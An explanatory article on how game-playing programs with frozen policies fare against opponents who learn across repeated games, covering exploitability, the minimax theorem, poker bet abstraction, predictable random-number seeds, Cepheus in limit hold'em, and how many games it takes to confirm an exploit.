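# Fixed game-playing policies against opponents who learn over repeated play

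## What it means to freeze a game-playing policy

Developers of programs that play poker, Go or Dota 2 usually train the program, often by having it play against copies of itself, and then release it and stop changing it. From then on the program has a *frozen policy*, meaning that its rule for choosing actions stays the same from one game to the next, but a person who plays against it repeatedly can remember earlier games and use what they learned. Game theory's standard answer to this asymmetry is an *equilibrium strategy*, which an opponent can study for as long as they like without gaining an advantage. How far that answer holds for actual programs depends on the game, on how close the program comes to equilibrium, and on what exactly stays fixed.

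*Adversarial Policies* (2019), a paper on attacks against trained agents, describes validating a model and then freezing it as standard practice in safety-critical systems, because retraining could introduce new faults. Game theorists call a fixed policy a *stationary strategy*, which Leyton-Brown and Wright define in *Repeated Games* as adopting the same strategy in every repetition of a game. A stationary player behaves as if each repetition brought an entirely new set of opponents (Burkov and Chaib-draa, *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, 2013), which is false for a program that plays the same people repeatedly.

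### Policy, best response and exploitability

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation an agent can observe. One round of rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so three numbers make up the whole policy. For example, a player might choose rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. If the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. The table shows what an opponent earns on average from each choice against this player.

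| Opponent's choice | From rock (40%) | From paper (30%) | From scissors (30%) | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Scissors | −0.4 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the *best response*, the strategy that does best against this policy. Paper averages 0.1 units per round, and the other choices average less, so mixing them in would lower the average. Over 1,000 rounds, paper earns about 100 units, give or take 26 for luck.

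An ordinary rock-paper-scissors player who saw a thousand papers in a row would start throwing scissors, but a frozen policy never does, so its opponent has no reason to disguise their strategy or hold back for later. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) states the general point that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem. The fixed player is then part of the environment, like a slot machine whose odds never change.

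A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and an equilibrium strategy is one player's part of it. In rock-paper-scissors that means choosing each option a third of the time. Redo the table for this uniform player and every total comes out at zero, so the opponent's choice makes no difference to the average result. Zero is also the *game value*, the average result each side can guarantee itself in a two-player zero-sum game. (In games that favour one seat the value is positive for one side and negative by the same amount for the other.)

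*Exploitability* is how much more than the game value a best response wins per game against a policy. Write *v\** for the game value from the agent's side and *v*(π, σ) for the average result of its policy π against an opponent's policy σ. Then

exploitability(π) = *v\** − min over σ of *v*(π, σ).

The 40/30/30 player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1 per round, and the uniform player's is 0. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a single strategy this way. Timbers and colleagues instead average over the policies in both seats, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

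The same arithmetic applies to programs entered in competitions. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) collected 43 programs from two tournaments held in the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. One of them throws 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, so an opponent who always throws rock wins an average of 0.4 units a round, or 400 a match. Against the uniform random program, the best average among the 43 was 1.2 units a match, which is about what noise would produce. But a uniform policy also earned nothing from the weak programs in the pool, while the strongest entrant, Greenberg, averaged 288 units a match.

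Exploitability measures the size of an agent's worst weakness but not how hard that weakness is to find, which is an important limitation when the agent is frozen. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play. It is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats either one every time. Yet a person could play the strong program for years without finding the line that beats it.

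### Frozen, patched and adapting online

Leaving the policy alone is one of three things a developer can do after release. The 40/30/30 player shows how the three differ.

If nobody touches it, the opponent who has settled on paper earns 0.1 a round for as long as the games continue.

Suppose instead that the developers see from the record of 1,000 rounds that paper keeps winning, and issue a *patch*, a change made between games or sessions after which the policy is fixed again. They cut rock to 30% and raise paper to 40%. On average, the opponent now earns nothing by throwing paper but earns 0.1 by throwing scissors, which beats the extra paper. The patch has removed one *exploit*, a method of play that wins repeatedly because of a particular weakness, and left another of the same size. In rock-paper-scissors, the developers could have moved to the equilibrium of a third each. Nobody can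 write down the equilibrium for Go or Dota 2, so a patch there corrects whichever weakness happened to show up.

The remaining arrangement is *online adaptation*, in which the agent changes its play during a series of games in response to the opponent. The agent then has no fixed policy to exploit, but an opponent may be able to exploit the rule by which it adapts. Copybot, a program in the tournament pool, follows a very simple rule. It throws whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous throw. Someone who throws paper every time will lose to it every round from the second onwards, but someone who has worked out the rule can win every round after the first. Having just thrown paper, they expect scissors and throw rock. Next they expect paper and throw scissors, and so on. Copybot therefore loses about one unit a round to its best response, ten times what the 40/30/30 player loses.

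### Cases that test the definition

Actual programs search, remember and roll dice, and it isn't always obvious whether "frozen" applies to them.

A frozen policy can still be random. It fixes the probabilities but not the individual choices, so the 40/30/30 player is frozen even though nobody can say what it will throw next. A policy gives separate probabilities for each situation, and an average over situations can hide a player who never randomises. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six current language models play a matching game in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. In the symmetric version, where equilibrium calls for an even split, one model playing the matcher chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster had listed the options in one order in half the prompts and in the other order in the rest, so the model still chose each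 option exactly 50% of the time overall. It would look like an equilibrium player to someone who saw only the totals, but an opponent who saw the prompt would beat it every time.

Nor is it enough that a program can work out the right mixture. In the replies Foster sampled, several models computed the equilibrium and then argued themselves into a single choice. Access to a random number generator helped the models that used it. Even so, an opponent who had studied half of the recorded choices earned roughly 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff on the other half, against four of the six models. (Some versions of the game were not zero-sum, so these percentages are not exploitability in the strict sense.)

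*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tested a language model with no record of earlier rounds in 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that had the full record of both sides' moves. Left to choose freely, the model lost consistently. When told to choose randomly, it still showed biases that the programs could exploit. When the prompt told it to write out a random string and calculate its throw from that string, its average score was about zero. The model still had no memory of earlier rounds, but its throws were close enough to uniform that the programs gained little from their record.

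A frozen policy can also use memory within a single game, as long as nothing it remembers carries over to the next one. A poker player's second bet depends on the first round of betting, which is part of the situation the player observes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) define the policy of their agent OpenAI Five as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) compares agents that keep their internal state from one episode to the next with agents whose state the experimenters reset, and treats the reset agents as unable to run a learning algorithm.

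It is harder to tell whether an agent that searches before each move is frozen, because it has no stored table of probabilities and computes what to do only on reaching a position. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, classify such programs by whether their output depends on earlier matches. If it doesn't, the program is *stateless*, and its policy is frozen however much it calculates before each move. One could in principle recover that policy by running the program on every position in the game. If the search uses random numbers, the policy is the resulting probability distribution over moves at each position.

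A searcher that keeps some of its earlier calculations is *stateful*, and querying it at every position can give misleading results. Šustr and colleagues show this with a deliberately simple program, PlayCache, in a variant of matching pennies. The first player picks heads or tails, chance puts the second player in one of two situations, and the second player picks without having seen the first player's choice. The first player wins one unit if the choices match and loses one if they don't. Any strategy for the second player is an equilibrium strategy if its probabilities of heads in the two situations average one half. Playing second, PlayCache picks heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, and stores both choices for reuse.

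Querying PlayCache about both situations, in either order, gives heads in one and tails in the other, a strategy with zero exploitability. But its first move is always heads, so a first player who opens with heads always wins the first match. Neither table of answers describes how PlayCache plays, and Šustr and colleagues point out that no fixed strategy does. PlayCache loses little here, since it plays an equilibrium strategy after the first match and its average result converges to the game value. But for a real search program that carries calculations over between games, low exploitability measured from such a table would not guarantee low exploitability in actual play.

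An agent with fixed weights (the numbers in a neural network that training sets) can still adapt if it reads the record of earlier games. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) built an early agent of this kind in *RL²*. Training sets the weights slowly, and the network then learns quickly through its internal activity, which carries over from one episode to the next. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as π(action | situation, context) with the weights constant. The context can include everything that happened in previous games. As it fills up, the same weights produce different play in the same situation, so the policy effectively works as a learning algorithm.

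An agent with frozen weights can still adapt its play. A researcher can test for this by keeping the current position fixed, changing the earlier games, and checking whether the agent's action probabilities change. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) could switch a poker agent between adaptive and fixed play just by showing it the earlier hands or masking them. Agents built on language models can adapt through written notes. *SAGE* (2026) describes one that keeps a summary of an opponent's behaviour over all past games and another of recent games, and passes both to a model whose parameters never change. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to adapt, changing the weights and changing the context, and a developer who says "we have not updated the model" has ruled out only the first.

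Whether a policy is frozen depends on what counts as one game. If the whole series counts as one long game, an agent that reads earlier games has a frozen policy, because it follows a fixed rule. That policy has a best response like any other, which is how Copybot loses. The more useful unit here is the single game, such as one round of rock-paper-scissors, one hand of poker, or one full game of Go. By that measure, an agent that reads earlier games adapts online, whether or not its weights change.

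### Four kinds of opponent

The 40/30/30 player has an exploitability of 0.1 regardless of its opponent, but opponents differ in how much of that 0.1 they can win and how soon.

A one-time player can rely only on general knowledge. People tend to open with rock, so a player who opens with paper might do slightly well against this agent, though more by luck than insight. A player who picks at random has an expected gain of zero. A weak policy can therefore face any number of one-time players without being reliably exploited, as long as they never share what they observe.

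A person who plays a frozen policy repeatedly can count its moves and look for patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses records of 411 people who made 129,087 choices against rock-paper-scissors programs, a little over 300 each. Some programs followed fixed patterns and others tracked the human's habits, but an opponent who understood the patterns could fully exploit any of them. Using data from a Facebook version of the game, Batzilis, Levitt and colleagues found in *Behavior in Strategic Settings* that players used information about their opponents' previous play, and did so more when the expected payoff was higher.

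When a community shares its findings, each member needs to play far fewer rounds. Ten rounds against the 40/30/30 player will show about four rocks, compared with about three from a uniform player, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion. A hundred people who pool ten rounds each will see about 400 rocks, compared with an expected 333 from a uniform player. Once one of them announces that paper wins, the others, including newcomers, can play it without gathering their own evidence. Foster points out that experience with one language model could also help an opponent against other instances of the same model under similar prompts, so wide adoption increases the information available about all of them. He leaves open whether the biases persist across settings and whether adaptive opponents learn to exploit them.

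The *trained adversary* is a program trained only to beat one fixed agent, and it need not play the game well otherwise. Its makers need a copy of the agent, or at least the ability to play against it as often as they like. With a copy of the 40/30/30 player, the adversary can sample a million throws in private and then play paper from the first round that counts, so the agent's owner sees nothing until the losses begin. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) had this kind of access to KataGo, a Go program well above human strength. They could run its network on any position they chose, but they could not read its weights. They note that anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source program has the same access.

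## Why an exact equilibrium strategy can be studied without harm

The makers of a trained adversary can work out an agent's probabilities before they play a game that counts. This knowledge helps against most policies, but it gives them no advantage on average against an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. This follows from the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann published in 1928.

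### The minimax theorem

The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is obvious from its symmetry, so an asymmetric game illustrates the theorem better. An agent and its opponent each secretly choose heads or tails. The agent wins 3 units if both choose heads, wins 1 if both choose tails, and loses 2 if the choices differ.

Suppose the agent has to announce its strategy before the opponent chooses. If it announces a definite choice, the opponent picks the other side and the agent loses 2 every time. It does much better by announcing only a probability *p* of heads and making the random draw afterwards. Its average result is then

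- 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 if the opponent chooses heads
- −2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p* if the opponent chooses tails

The opponent will choose whichever of these results is lower. One rises with *p* and the other falls, so the agent does best where they cross, at *p* = 3/8. Both results are then −1/8, so no reply can make the agent lose more than an eighth of a unit per game on average.

Now suppose the opponent first announces that it will play heads with probability *q*. The agent averages 5*q* − 2 by choosing heads and 1 − 3*q* by choosing tails, and it picks whichever is higher. The opponent minimizes this higher average by setting *q* to 3/8, and the agent again averages −1/8.

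One would expect an advantage for whoever goes second, since they know exactly what they are facing. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, start from the same intuition before giving von Neumann's result, which is that in every finite two-player zero-sum game the order makes no difference:

max over π of min over σ of *v*(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of *v*(π, σ) = *v\**.

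The left-hand side is the most the agent can guarantee when it announces first. The middle expression is what it gets when the opponent announces first, and *v\** is the game value. A policy that achieves the left-hand side is an equilibrium strategy, so in this game the agent's equilibrium strategy is to choose heads with probability 3/8.

Freund and Schapire's proof uses repeated play. A learner announces a mixture every round and the opponent always gives the most damaging reply, so the learner cannot average more than the best announce-first guarantee. After each round, the learner shifts weight towards the choices that would have done well. Over enough rounds, the learner earns almost as much as the best single mixture would have earned against the same replies. The average of those replies is itself a mixture, and the best response to it earns at least the announce-second value. The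 learner's average therefore comes within a shrinking margin of the announce-second value, even though the learner announces first every round. Since that average cannot exceed the best announce-first guarantee, the two values must be equal.

A frozen policy that anyone may study is effectively an announced strategy, which game theorists call *commitment*. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) analyse games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower gives a best reply. They find that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as when both sides choose simultaneously. In a zero-sum game they can't be higher, because the follower can hold the leader to *v\** by playing an equilibrium strategy. The leader therefore gets exactly *v\** and loses nothing by announcing the strategy.

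The leader announces its probabilities but not the choice it draws from them in each game. An agent in the heads-and-tails game can publish its probability of 3/8 without harm, but it loses 2 units a game if it shows the opponent each choice in advance.

### From one game to many

Let the agent play the same policy π in *N* games. Before game *t* the opponent has a record of all the earlier games, and may have spent months on it. Whatever they conclude, all they can do with it is choose some strategy σₜ for the next game. The agent's policy has not changed and its random draws are new, so its average result in game *t*, given that record, is *v*(π, σₜ). If π is an equilibrium strategy, this is at least *v\**. The same holds for every record the opponent might have, so it also holds on average over all of them. Adding up the games gives

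expected total over *N* games ≥ *N* × *v\**.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the opponent learns. Even if the opponent loses fifty games on purpose to set a trap, or changes styles every evening, the strategy's guaranteed minimum expected payoff stays the same.

The opponent can't get around this with a long-term scheme either. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that in any equilibrium of a repeated zero-sum game, both players play a single-game equilibrium after every history that can actually occur. If one player's choice ever left the other a profitable deviation, the other could take the profit and then play their safe strategy for the rest of the series, and no later punishment could push them below the game value.

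Few real policies are exact equilibria. If a policy's exploitability is ε, its worst average result in a single game is *v\** − ε, and the same steps give

expected total over *N* games ≥ *N*(*v\** − ε).

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy with this kind of single-game guarantee *ε-safe*. If an agent in the heads-and-tails game chooses heads half the time instead of three-eighths of the time, it averages −1/2 against an opponent who always chooses tails. Its exploitability is 3/8. Over 1,000 games, its floor is −500 units, compared with −125 for the equilibrium strategy.

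A much smaller error also adds up, but more slowly. If ε is a thousandth of a unit, the opponent can gain one unit over 1,000 games and 1,000 units over a million. A best response to a frozen policy gains ε per game on average, so the opponent can reach this bound. Luck hides the loss at first, because random swings in the total grow with the square root of *N*, while the loss grows in proportion to *N*.

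### What the guarantee assumes

The bound depends on six premises:

- The game has two players.
- Their payoffs are zero-sum.
- The policy's guarantee covers every legal position and action that an opponent can bring about.
- The opponent cannot see or predict the agent's random draws.
- The game the agent plays has the same rules as the game its developers solved.
- Each game counts separately, and the results simply add up.

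In a game that has more than two players or isn't zero-sum, an agent can still look for the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff, but an equilibrium strategy may not be that policy. The other premises can fail even in an ordinary two-player game, and they fail in different ways.

### Actions missing from the solved game

In no-limit poker the players choose how much to bet. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that the two-player version of no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to go through even once. Developers therefore solve a smaller game that includes only some bet sizes, and the program rounds any other bet to a nearby one. Brown and Sandholm consider it reasonable to treat a bet of $101 as $100, but the right response to a bet of $150 is probably quite different from the right response to either $100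 or $200.

A simplified position shows where the damage comes from. The pot holds $100, and the opponent bets with either a winning hand or a worthless one. The agent must call or fold. If the bet is $200, the agent should call a third of the time. A bluff then wins the $100 pot two times in three and loses $200 otherwise, so it breaks even on average.

Now the opponent bets $150, a size not in the solved game. If the program treats the bet as $200, it still calls a third of the time, but the bluffer is risking only $150. Each bluff earns $16.67 on average, so the opponent can profitably bluff with every worthless hand. If the program treats the bet as $100, it calls half the time. Bluffing then loses money, but a winning hand collects an extra $75 on average, compared with $60 against the correct response. The same program has no weakness in the smaller game, where the only bets are $100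 and $200.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) measured the effect in a small poker variant with three bet sizes, using a program that had solved the game with only two. When the program rounded the missing bet with the best available method, its exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/game), or almost one and a half big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. When the program instead calculated a new response to the actual bet, its exploitability fell to 119 mbb/game. This technique was part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at this form of poker.

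Recalculating the strategy during play can also lose the guarantee. Earlier programs assumed, when recalculating, that the opponent had followed the program's own precomputed strategy up to that point, and an opponent can break that assumption by playing differently. In one test game, this method raised exploitability from 41.3 to 397 mbb/game. A safer version, designed so that the opponent should gain nothing from the recalculation whatever hand they held, lowered it to 9.84. The earlier method can work well, but not reliably. In another test game, its exploitability was 5.51, against 22.6 for the safer version.

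### Random draws the opponent can predict

The uniform rock-paper-scissors player has an exploitability of zero in theory. As a program, it usually takes its throws from a *pseudorandom generator*, a formula that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. An opponent who has the formula and the seed can calculate each next throw, and would win 1,000 units over 1,000 rounds from a player that should have broken even. The program still plays each throw a third of the time, but the opponent's choice now depends on the draw, and the derivation requires the two to be independent.

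This happened in a 1999 programming contest. The organiser, Darse Billings, had told entrants in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999) that trying to crack the random number function was against the spirit of the event. Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus that cracked the function and scored 100% against the uniform player. Billings congratulated him and kept the program out of the official competition.

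Even if nobody leaks a generator's 32-bit seed, an opponent who knows the formula and has a fast enough computer can usually work out the seed from the throws. The generator can produce only about 4.3 billion sequences, and each throw rules out roughly two thirds of the remaining candidates, so about two dozen throws will usually leave one. The opponent can then win every round that follows.

Hubáček and colleagues prove a general version of this. In any two-player zero-sum game where equilibrium play requires randomness, the players need an amount of true randomness that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which no seed of fixed length can supply. An opponent with unlimited computing power can exploit the shortfall by reconstructing the randomness the player used.

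A cryptographic generator is enough against real opponents, because they have limited computing power and no feasible calculation can distinguish its output from true randomness. This depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that they exist, but nobody has proved it. Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient program can gain an advantage over any player who uses too little randomness. They leave open how large that advantage could be.

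Restarting a frozen agent is a further risk, because a uniform player that goes back to the same seed before every match makes the same throws every time. Billings required entrants who wrote their own generators to use a fixed seed, so that he could reproduce the results. He wanted each match to be played with no memory of earlier ones, so his entrants could not have taken advantage of the repetition, but a person who wrote down the throws could.

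### Changed rules and linked games

An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be unexploitable only under the exact rules it was computed for. Suppose a website offers rock-paper-scissors with double payment for winning with rock, but its owner still uses the uniform player from the ordinary game. An opponent who always throws rock wins 2 units a third of the time and loses 1 a third of the time, for an average gain of a third of a unit per round. This makes the uniform player more than three times as exploitable as the 40/30/30 player was under the ordinary rules. The equilibrium of the new game is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. A cardroom that takes a fee from each pot also changes the game, since a strategy that breaks even before the fee loses money after it.

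The sum over *N* games also assumes that a unit won in one game is worth as much as a unit won in any other. That fails when players carry their money from game to game until one is broke, and care only about who ends up with all of it. *Repeated zero-sum games with budget* (Sørensen, 2012) shows that the weaker player in such a match should want higher stakes. Suppose an agent wins a coin in 49% of rounds and loses one in the rest, and each side starts with ten coins. By Sørensen's formula, the agent wins the match about 40% of the time. Doubling the stakes doubles its average loss per round but raises its chance of winning the match to 45%, because a shorter match leaves more to luck.

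Sørensen also constructs a game in which the agent's only equilibrium strategy can draw a round or lose a coin but never win one. This strategy keeps the average loss per round as low as possible, but it cannot win the match. Another strategy loses twice as much per round on average but wins a coin almost half the time. In a version where it wins 49% of rounds, an agent that starts with nine of the ten coins wins the last one, and with it the match, about 88% of the time. The equilibrium guarantee still holds, but it covers average coins per round, while the players are trying to win the match.

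That game was constructed to illustrate the problem, which may be smaller in actual formats. Sørensen reports that in earlier work on a two-player poker tournament, maximising the chips won in each hand was only slightly worse than maximising the chance of winning the tournament. Poker researchers usually avoid the problem. In the version of no-limit hold'em that Brown and Sandholm used, for example, both players start every hand with $20,000, regardless of the previous hand's result.

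### What an equilibrium player gives up

Even when every premise holds, the agent is guaranteed only the game value. That value can be zero or, as in the heads-and-tails game, negative. An equilibrium player may also win very little from an opponent who plays badly.

Billings barred the uniform player from his contest and told entrants they shouldn't want to enter it, because he was certain it would finish in the middle of the rankings. McCracken and Bowling later ran fifty tournaments between the uniform player and 24 programs from the competition, all of which tried to predict their opponents. It came 20th out of 25 because it won almost nothing from the weak programs.

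Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because no throw is a mistake against a uniform player. In poker, folding a very strong hand is a mistake, and an equilibrium player profits from it without having to notice it. But an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit its opponent any further. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, objects that such strategies fail to use the data from repeated play. McCracken and Bowling agree that such strategies can win much less than the game and the opponent allow, but they also see a compensating advantage in being able to calculate them in advance. They work from the first game, with no weak opening period while the agent models its opponent.

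### The nearest real case: limit hold'em

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, came very close to an exact equilibrium in a game that people play for serious money. *Heads-up* means two players, and *limit* means that the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. Because the bets are fixed, the game has only about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for the researchers to solve the whole game without leaving out any bet sizes.

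Bowling, Burch and colleagues described the method and later results in the extended version, published in 2017. Their algorithm plays the game against itself and keeps a running score of how much better each action would have done at each decision point, then favours the actions that would have done well. The learner in Freund and Schapire's proof uses the same basic idea. The computation ran for 68.5 days on a 200-machine cluster. The researchers then calculated the best response to the resulting program, Cepheus, and found an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, a little under a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

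The same calculation shows that the dealer has the advantage. As the dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/game on average against any opponent. As the non-dealer, it loses at most 89.7 mbb/game on average, so the value of the game to the dealer is between those two figures. The non-dealer loses on average even with perfect play, so an equilibrium player breaks even only because the players take turns as dealer.

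Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus on a public website in January 2015, where visitors could play against it and inspect its strategy. Over about two years, 39,564 usernames played 3.56 million hands, and Cepheus won 169.9 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 5.2. Most visitors quit before finishing a single 100-hand match, so this average is weak evidence of how Cepheus does against strong players. To measure that, the researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands, and measured results on the other half so that the same luck would not affect both. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/game. These results don't test Cepheus's remaining weakness, because even if every visitor had played the best response throughout, its loss of 0.986 mbb/game would have been too small to detect with a margin of error of 5.2.

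Bowling and colleagues used matches against older poker programs to measure the winnings an equilibrium player gives up. They compared each program's average loss to Cepheus with its loss to a best response.

| Program | Loss to a best response (mbb/game) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
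| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Cepheus won less than a tenth of what could have been won from most of these programs, and only about 4% from Hyperborean 2009. Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable of the five, yet it lost less to Cepheus than either of the two programs before it in the table. An equilibrium player can therefore win little from an opponent that has a very large weakness.

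Cepheus is not an exact equilibrium, so its developers had to decide how close was close enough. They called the game *essentially weakly solved*. *Weakly* means that the strategy secures the game value from the start of the game, though not necessarily from every position that could arise. *Essentially* means that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the strategy from a perfect one with 95% confidence. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best response to Cepheus. Bowling says in the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) that even this player "still cannot be certain they are actually winning."

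Seventy years at that pace is about 61.3 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime total has a standard deviation of 5 × √61,300,000, or about 39,000 big blinds. For 95% confidence, the player needs to be 1.64 standard deviations ahead, which is about 64,000 big blinds, or just over 1 mbb per hand. A perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus on average over the same period. That opponent would still finish behind in about one such lifetime in sixteen, and would finish with a statistically significant lead in a little under half.

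The test applies to one person who judges only from their own results. If a hundred such players pooled their lifetime results, the combined lead would be about 15 standard deviations, too large to attribute to luck. The developers also calculated the exact size of the weakness and published it, so anyone can learn that it exists without playing a hand. But a player who knows the best response perfectly wins only about one big blind per thousand hands.

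## How many games an opponent needs to find a weakness

An opponent of Cepheus can look up its weakness, because the developers calculated it. Most frozen agents play games too large for that calculation, so an opponent has to learn about any weakness from experience. The opponent needs to find a candidate exploit, confirm that it wins by more than luck, and then carry it out reliably. This can take a handful of games or more than a person could play in a lifetime, but it is always easier if the agent's policy doesn't change.

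### Why freezing helps the learner

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, give the equations behind the earlier point that a fixed opponent becomes part of the environment. Let *s* be the current situation, *a* the learner's action and *b* the agent's action, which the agent chooses with fixed probability π(*b* | *s*). If the rules of the game lead to a new situation *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), the learner faces

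*P̃*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = sum over *b* of π(*b* | *s*) × *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*).

Averaging the payoff over *b* in the same way removes the agent's choice from the problem and leaves a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of one player acting in an environment with fixed odds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring higher rewards, is designed for this kind of problem.

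A learner facing a fixed policy can combine results from its first game and its thousandth, because both came from the same odds. If the agent changed its policy every 100 rounds, an opponent who needed 190 rounds to confirm an exploit would never finish. The learner's task is also simpler because at least one best response to a fixed policy picks a single action in each situation, as "always throw paper" does.

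Developers also use fixed opponents in training. When an agent plays against its current self, its opponent changes every time it improves. Rho and colleagues, who train simulated robots to compete, therefore keep frozen copies of earlier policies and hold the chosen opponent fixed throughout each match.

### Confirming that an exploit wins

Suppose a line of play gains δ per game on average, and the result of a single game has a standard deviation of σ. After *N* games the expected gain is *N*δ, while luck moves the total by about σ√*N*. A one-sided 95% test, which a player with no real advantage would pass 5% of the time, requires a lead of 1.645 standard deviations. The expected gain reaches that lead when

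*N* ≈ (1.645σ/δ)².

Against the 40/30/30 rock-paper-scissors player, an opponent who always throws paper gains an average of 0.1 per round with a standard deviation of 0.83, so *N* is about 190 rounds. After that many rounds, the opponent has only an even chance of passing the test, because their total gain is as likely to be below its expected value as above it. With four times as many rounds, about 750, they would pass 95% of the time.

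Because δ is squared, a leak a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many games to confirm. The amount of luck matters just as much. In limit hold'em the standard deviation is about 5 big blinds per hand, the figure Bowling and colleagues used in their lifetime calculation. The swings are larger in no-limit because a player can bet everything on one hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds over a million simulated no-limit hands with stacks of 100 big blinds.

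Deeper stacks make winnings vary more from hand to hand. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested a program whose strategy is fixed even though it computes each move during play. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand (492 mbb/game) from 33 professionals over 44,852 hands. That average was just over four standard errors above zero, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 big blinds per hand.

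| Size of leak | Limit (σ = 5) | No-limit, 100-blind stacks (σ = 13) | No-limit, 200-blind stacks (σ ≈ 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mbb/game | 6,800 hands | 46,000 | 170,000 |
| 10 mbb/game | 680,000 | 4.6 million | 17 million |
| 1 mbb/game | 68 million | 460 million | 1.7 billion |

Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that poker players call a win rate of 100 mbb/game immense. At 200 hands an hour, confirming a weakness that loses this much takes 34 hours in limit and 850 hours in no-limit with deeper stacks.

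These figures assume that the opponent looks only at total winnings, which include luck from hands unrelated to the exploit. An opponent who suspects a specific weakness can test it in far fewer hands. In the earlier poker example, the program treats a $150 bet as $200. Each bluff of that size earns $16.67 on average with a standard deviation of about $118, so the formula gives about 135 bluffs. If the big blind is $10 and the chance to bluff comes up once in 100 hands, that takes 13,500 hands. An opponent who watched only total winnings would need about 1.6 million hands, because the same bluffs add an average of only 17 mbb per hand.

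### Finding the exploit in the first place

The formula applies once the opponent knows what to test. Getting that far can take much longer, especially when the winning line is long.

If an agent loses only to one sequence of ten moves, with three plausible choices at each step, an opponent choosing at random would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, games on average to find it. Confirming it would then take about five games, since an evenly matched player wins five in a row only once in 32 attempts. If each correct move visibly improved the result, the opponent could work out the sequence one move at a time and would need at most 30 games, assuming luck doesn't affect the results.

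Finding a weakness is even harder if the early moves look bad by themselves, like a chess sacrifice whose follow-up nobody has seen. An opponent who plays the correct first move and continues at random completes the winning line once in 19,683 games. In the other games that first move does worse than the alternatives, so an opponent who judges moves by their average results will stop playing it long before seeing it work.

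Timbers and colleagues compared two policies with almost the same exploitability in Leduc poker, a six-card game invented for research. One always folded, and the other roughly approximated an equilibrium. The second was harder for their training program to exploit.

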